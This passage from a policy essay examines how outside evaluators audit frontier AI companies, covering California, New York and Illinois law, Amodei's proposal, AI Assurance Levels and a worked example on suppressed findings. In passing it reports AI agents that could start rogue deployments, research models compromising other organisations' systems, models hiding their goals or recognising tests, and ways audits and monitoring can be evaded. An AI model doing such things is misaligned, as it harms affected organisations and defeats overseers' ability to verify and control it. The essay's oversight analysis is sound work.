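These provisions require the evaluator to evaluate the model itself, so an outsider who only reviewed the company's own test results would not satisfy them. An embedded team could satisfy them if it ran tests as well as reading records.

### Disclosure in California and New York

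California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When one of these companies releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose whether outside evaluators were involved. Publishing this information in a system card meets the requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

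A company that used no outside evaluators can therefore comply by saying so. The requirement still helps customers and journalists see which companies used none. It is much less useful for comparing companies that did use them, since three working days of API access and three months in the company's office both count as involvement.

An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them.

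Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust outside verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group cites an AI policy report that California's governor commissioned, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public knew.

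*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53, calling it a critical first step that relies on companies' expertise while producing evidence for later laws. But it concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. One of the report's co-authors works at Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic.

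The critics have the stronger argument. METR relied partly on confidential details about the staff survey when it found weaknesses in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to share those details.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither New York nor California requires an annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized", so a company can probably use much of the same paperwork in all three states.

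### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and starting a year later, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance.

The company chooses and hires its auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits, so the auditor may want to be hired again. A lot will depend on how strictly Illinois applies the word "independent". Accenture would be an obvious test case, because it has the staff for such an audit but also sells services based on Claude.

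The auditor will have a wide range of material to check. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a company's safety framework must cover its risk assessments, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, use of third-party evaluations, and the risks of using models internally. The Act also sets rules for the auditor's access. Checking whether a company follows its policy on internal use, for example, would require records of that use, which a tester with only API access never sees.

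Companies must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send copies to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), which described the bill before Pritzker signed it. They must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. An investigator looking into a later accident could then compare the full report with the public version.

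However, poor work can pass a compliance audit, which is a serious limitation. If a company's framework promises that staff will assess each model's ability to automate research before release, an auditor can confirm that they did so without judging whether the assessment was any good. Anthropic's staff survey might well have passed such an audit. A company could also make audits easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

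Annual audits can also miss what happens between them, just as the Hugging Face incident fell between METR's first company-wide assessment and its next planned one. Illinois partly covers this gap by requiring other reports. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The deadline shrinks to 24 hours when somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use.

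External review fits the audit best of the three arrangements. A pre-deployment evaluation would not be enough by itself, because it shows how a model behaves but gives little evidence of whether the company kept its promises. An embedded team could do the audit, probably better than a visiting reviewer, if Illinois considered the team independent.

### Can a company turn down a government tester?

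In the UK and the US, government bodies test AI models by agreement with the companies that develop them. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests unreleased models that companies agree to provide. No statute gives it the power to demand a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests by agreement. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

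Because the testing is voluntary, the institutes have to negotiate their time and access. The UK institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 and no legal right to more time.

Refusing a non-binding government request could still hurt a company, because the government is often also a customer and may become the regulator. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the US government asked it to. We don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

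The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering a recall. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a company that refuses access. These powers apply whether or not the company signed the Code. But the Commission uses them to investigate particular concerns, so they don't guarantee outside testing before a model's release.

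### Amodei's November proposal

In September 2026, Dario Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. On 30 November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making them compulsory for every frontier AI company, as one of five principles for American legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei's reason was that a single careless company could endanger the public even if most others operated safely.

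Three of the principles would directly affect outside evaluation:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model each time it began training one or using one internally. It would publicly disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
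- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would give them "roughly employee-like access", so that they could judge whether safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described.

The other two principles concern the speed of development. One would make a company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

The testing principle would require an evaluation before deployment, and the embedding principle would require a team inside the company, so neither could replace the other. External review alone would satisfy neither. Licensing would also let the government decide who is competent and independent, which companies now mostly decide for themselves.

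The November outline is much stronger than a draft bill Anthropic was showing legislators in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. They would have 72 hours to report any such risk they found. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

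Very few real findings would meet that standard. METR's conclusion that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment was a serious warning, but nobody could have shown that it meant 50 imminent deaths. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

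The October draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, Illinois could keep its audits.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture here means that a leading company shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford.

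Sacks had made this argument more specifically in October. Anthropic's draft bill counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The objection to a fixed threshold is fair, because training runs of a given size become cheaper every year. Legislators could address it by raising the threshold over time or by using a revenue threshold, as California and Illinois do.

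Anthropic could gain from the embedding rule too. It already hosts METR and has budgeted for more evaluators, so the rule would cost it little extra, while a competitor would have to start from nothing. But the waiting period and the power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the company, Lifland (2026) backs all three of the plan's evaluation principles in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but thinks the overall plan doesn't go far enough.

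Anthropic's interest in the outcome is therefore a good reason for somebody else to write the details, especially who licenses the evaluators and who pays them, but a weak reason to reject outside testing. The main alternative, which Sacks supports according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, is to leave safety to the developers. That would give the same companies even more control.

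Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, also distrusts Amodei's motives but wants stronger rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out in September that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR had no such penalties. The November outline partly addresses this problem by letting the government block models. It would work only if officials were willing to act on evaluators' findings, and Lifland expects many of the officials' decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

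None of this is likely to become federal law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. In interviews with Stanton, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the administration to veto whatever Congress passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

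## How much confidence does each arrangement justify?

Most of these laws determine whether an outsider has to examine a company, but they don't help readers tell a strong examination from a weak one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They rate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, from "limited" at AAL-1 to "very high" at AAL-4. The separate access levels, AL1 to AL3, cover only what an evaluator gets to use and for how long.

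### What the auditor takes on trust

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to believe without checking. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find honest mistakes and careless work, but would probably miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues designed the two higher levels to catch deception as well. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could still miss |
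|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about its training, safeguards and practices | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, and gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; about $1 million or more | That the areas it samples are representative, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
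| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Well-studied cryptography | Completely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company claims it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy, interview a few people and get the company to confirm the claim in writing. An AAL-2 auditor would pick a sample of agents and look for their monitoring logs. If one team had forgotten to turn the monitor on, the auditor would find out only if the sample included one of that team's agents. At AAL-3, the auditor could see records of all the company's computing, look for agents missing from the company's list, and get an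 alert when something changed. An AAL-4 auditor would assume somebody might have falsified those records, so it would also test the hardware and inspect the data centres without warning.

Few situations call for that much suspicion. Brundage and colleagues have in mind cases like a US-China agreement on AI safety, where neither side would accept the other's word.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. This guards against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might study a well-behaved public model without learning of a riskier internal one, or the company might loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm as an agent with many tools. The company might also protect its public product well but leave the servers that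 store its weights exposed. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of these errors, so its conclusion applies to one system and goes out of date quickly.

### Why the best work of 2025 reached only AAL-1

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with early or privileged access usually got little more than an API. Evaluators assessed models much more often than company decision-making, and companies frequently updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them.

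Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so the rating doesn't reflect hostility toward METR. The review was better informed than nearly anything before it, but METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. AAL-1 allows this, though some professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

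The paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It estimated that AAL-2 would be achievable by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

By these criteria, even a good pre-deployment evaluation reaches only AAL-1. METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits that level fairly well. METR had API access to two versions of the model, the raw chain of thought, and written answers from OpenAI about matters it couldn't check. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was too short even for AAL-1, however good the tests were. An external review can also reach AAL-1, but more documentation won't raise it to AAL-2 unless the reviewer can check that documentation against direct evidence.

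### Obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4

An auditor at the two highest levels has to know that it has seen everything important, which is much harder than judging the material it has seen. Important events can be easy to miss, since an employee could turn off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Compute accounting would help auditors detect hidden models. The auditor estimates how much computing power the company's chips could have supplied, subtracts what the known training runs and products used, and asks about the rest. If the remainder is small, it wasn't enough to train a very large model. But this method requires complete and trustworthy records, and Brundage and colleagues consider it technically challenging to do well. A small remainder also wouldn't rule out a stolen model or a few dangerous agents, since neither needs much computing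 power.

Companies are often most protective of the records that would reassure an auditor. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually ease this conflict by letting a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. This cryptographic method is not yet efficient enough to be practical at scale.

A company can change a model's tools or filters almost instantly, so even a complete audit can be out of date the next day. AAL-3 and AAL-4 therefore need continuous monitoring that alerts the auditor to changes and downgrades the certificate when its assumptions no longer hold.

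The paper also suggests simpler methods, including background checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and embedded auditors with at least as much access as an employee. It therefore presented embedding as a practical step towards high assurance in January 2026, months before the companies' pledges. The paper says such methods should be enough for early AAL-3 trials, though not all of them would scale. With significant investment, it estimates that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though it describes both dates as uncertain.

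### Where the embedded pilots fall

The paper came out ten months before OpenAI's pilots, so it doesn't assess them. The embedded work of late 2026 falls mostly between AAL-1 and AAL-2 by the paper's criteria.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic came close to AAL-2. It took eleven weeks and used computing records and interviews, so METR could make its own estimate. But AAL-2 calls for direct access to key systems and for the auditor to re-run some of the company's tests. METR never had access to the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores.

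The six-person METR team now at Anthropic has the best chance of reaching AAL-2, because its access resembles that of the company's own risk assessors and has no announced end date. Its chances depend largely on whether it uses that access to reproduce results or mostly to read what Anthropic's staff have written.

At OpenAI, the level depends on how broad the claim is. METR can sample checkpoints and training records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it could reach AAL-2 for that run. It could conclude much less about the company's other models. Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but AAL-2 would also call for reproducing a sample of them to verify that OpenAI ran them as described. Transluce's six-week review is also closer in length to an AAL-1 audit. Goodfire doesn't belong on the scale, because its main job is to help OpenAI's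 researchers.

Apollo Research is the hardest to classify. Its four-month engagement and its access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring records would fit AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor must assume that its samples are representative, and OpenAI selects the models and data, as well as the employees Apollo may speak to freely. That assumption is reasonable when the auditor draws 300 transcripts at random, but much weaker when the company picks them. Apollo may therefore reach AAL-2 for the part of training it can see, and at most AAL-1 for OpenAI as a whole.

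None of these teams is close to AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine any system, process or decision over several years. The pilots do have a few of its features. AAL-3 requires auditors to be paid by someone other than the company they audit, and METR takes no money from the companies it assesses. AAL-3 also requires an oversight body to receive unredacted reports, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can read the assessors' full reports, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press. But the AAL-3 body could also inspect the audit itself, and a committee of the audited organisation is a weak substitute for an outside regulator.

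Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level and what the audit excluded. Stating both would be especially useful for the OpenAI pilots, because a reader could easily take "AAL-2 for one training run" to mean "AAL-2 for OpenAI".

### An invented example of suppressed findings

An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence. A member of the public may have good reason to be less confident, because the company may have kept some findings out of the report.

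The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. Let *p* be the chance that a company has a serious problem before anyone looks, *d* the chance that the evaluator finds the problem if it exists, and *r* the chance that a finding is published. A problem becomes public only if the evaluator finds it and the finding gets out, which has a chance of *dr*. Assume that there are no false alarms. If no finding appears, the chance that the company has a problem anyway is

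p(1 − dr) / (p(1 − dr) + 1 − p)

Now take 100 companies and let *p* be 0.2, so 20 of them have a serious problem and 80 don't.

| Arrangement | *d* | *r* | Problems found | Problems published | Companies with no published finding | Chance that such a company has a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow access, free publication | 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 94, of which 14 have a problem | 15% |
| Deep access, half of findings suppressed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 92, of which 12 have a problem | 13% |
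| Deep access, free publication | 0.8 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 84, of which 4 have a problem | 5% |

The evaluator with deep access finds nearly three times as many problems as the one with shallow access. But if companies suppress half of those findings, a reader who sees no reported problems learns only slightly more than from the shallow evaluation. If companies suppressed more than 62.5%, the reader would learn more from the shallow one.

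Disclosing that something was removed can fix this without making the companies publish their secrets. Suppose the evaluator still can't publish eight of its 16 findings, but can always tell readers that the company removed something. Eight reports now contain a finding and eight contain a notice. The other 84 contain neither, and only four of those companies have a problem, so the chance that a company with a clean report has a problem is back to about 5%.

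In this simple version, a notice proves that the company has a problem, but real companies also remove harmless trade secrets. If a quarter of the 84 reports with nothing to hide also carried a notice, 29 companies' reports would carry one, and only nine of those companies (31%) would have a problem. A company whose report had neither a finding nor a notice would still have a 5% chance of having a problem. Because the notice would be much less informative, a redaction summary statement should cover whether the missing material mattered as well as whether anything is missing.

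### What the example leaves out

The starting figure of 20% is arbitrary. A reader who began at 50% would end up at 41%, 38% and 17% for the three arrangements. Two people can therefore read the same clean report and reasonably disagree about how worried to be.

The value of *d* also depends on the problem, since an evaluator may be very good at finding an unmonitored agent but poor at finding a model that hides its goals. If evaluation awareness reduced *d* from 0.8 to 0.2, even a clean report from an evaluator with deep access and free publication would leave a 17% chance of a problem, only slightly lower than before the evaluation.

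*d* and *r* are also not independent. A company has the strongest reason to suppress its worst findings, so suppressing half of all findings could remove much more than half of the important information. Letting evaluators publish freely may also lead companies to show them less, but in this example *d* would have to fall by half, from 0.8 to 0.4, before readers were as badly off as when companies suppress half of the findings.

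A finding can also help without being published. If the companies fixed all eight suppressed problems, only four of the 92 companies with no published finding would still have a problem. The public would then be safer than it had reason to believe. The formula measures what readers can infer about the companies' safety, which may be quite different from how safe the companies are.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, differences in severity, and new problems that can appear after the evaluators leave. Companies with something to hide may refuse to take part, in which case *p* would differ between the companies that invite evaluators and those that don't.

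### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluations produce useful results, now that key AI companies have committed to letting evaluators in. The formula makes the same distinction as the title. It has no term for access, so access helps only if it raises *d*. Even with desks, laptops and every document in the building, a team with no good way to detect the problem would have a *d* close to zero, and its clean report would leave the reader's estimate at about 20%.

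METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, which was unusually good access at the time. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. People outside the companies had even less information. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, outsiders had no way to reproduce or verify what had happened.

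Repeatable tests would help close this gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results, and to record their methods in enough detail for another auditor to follow. An oversight body could then have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access and compare the two teams' conclusions. If they differed, readers would learn that the result depended on who did the work.

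Tests like these could also give a rough value for *d*, which is currently a guess. A company could plant known problems in its systems, such as an unmonitored agent or a training task that rewards deception, without telling the evaluator where they are. If the evaluator found eight out of ten, the best estimate of *d* would be 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.97. In the invented example, the chance of a problem after a clean report could then be anywhere from less than 1% to 12%. Finding 80 out of 100 would narrow that range to between about 3% and 7%. Only a test that takes little effort to repeat could include that many planted problems, and even then they might be easier to find than real ones.

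Companies and models can learn to pass a repeatable test. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the tests used to verify AI models are not independent of what they measure, because the same competitive pressures shape both. Auditors can reduce the problem by keeping their questions private, getting companies to promise not to train on them, and including distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had seen them.

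Technology may make that privacy easier to enforce. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" evaluation that runs inside a secure enclave, so the company can't see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Earlier trials of this kind used only small models that weren't in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, took no compensation for its part.

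An enclave keeps a fixed set of test questions hidden from the company, but the model still has to read them and may recognise that it is being tested. Enclaves are also poorly suited to the open-ended work of embedded teams, but those teams can turn what they find into new tests. For example, if METR found a kind of misbehaviour that the monitors had missed in OpenAI's training run, it could write a private test for that behaviour, and another evaluator could run the test on every later model.
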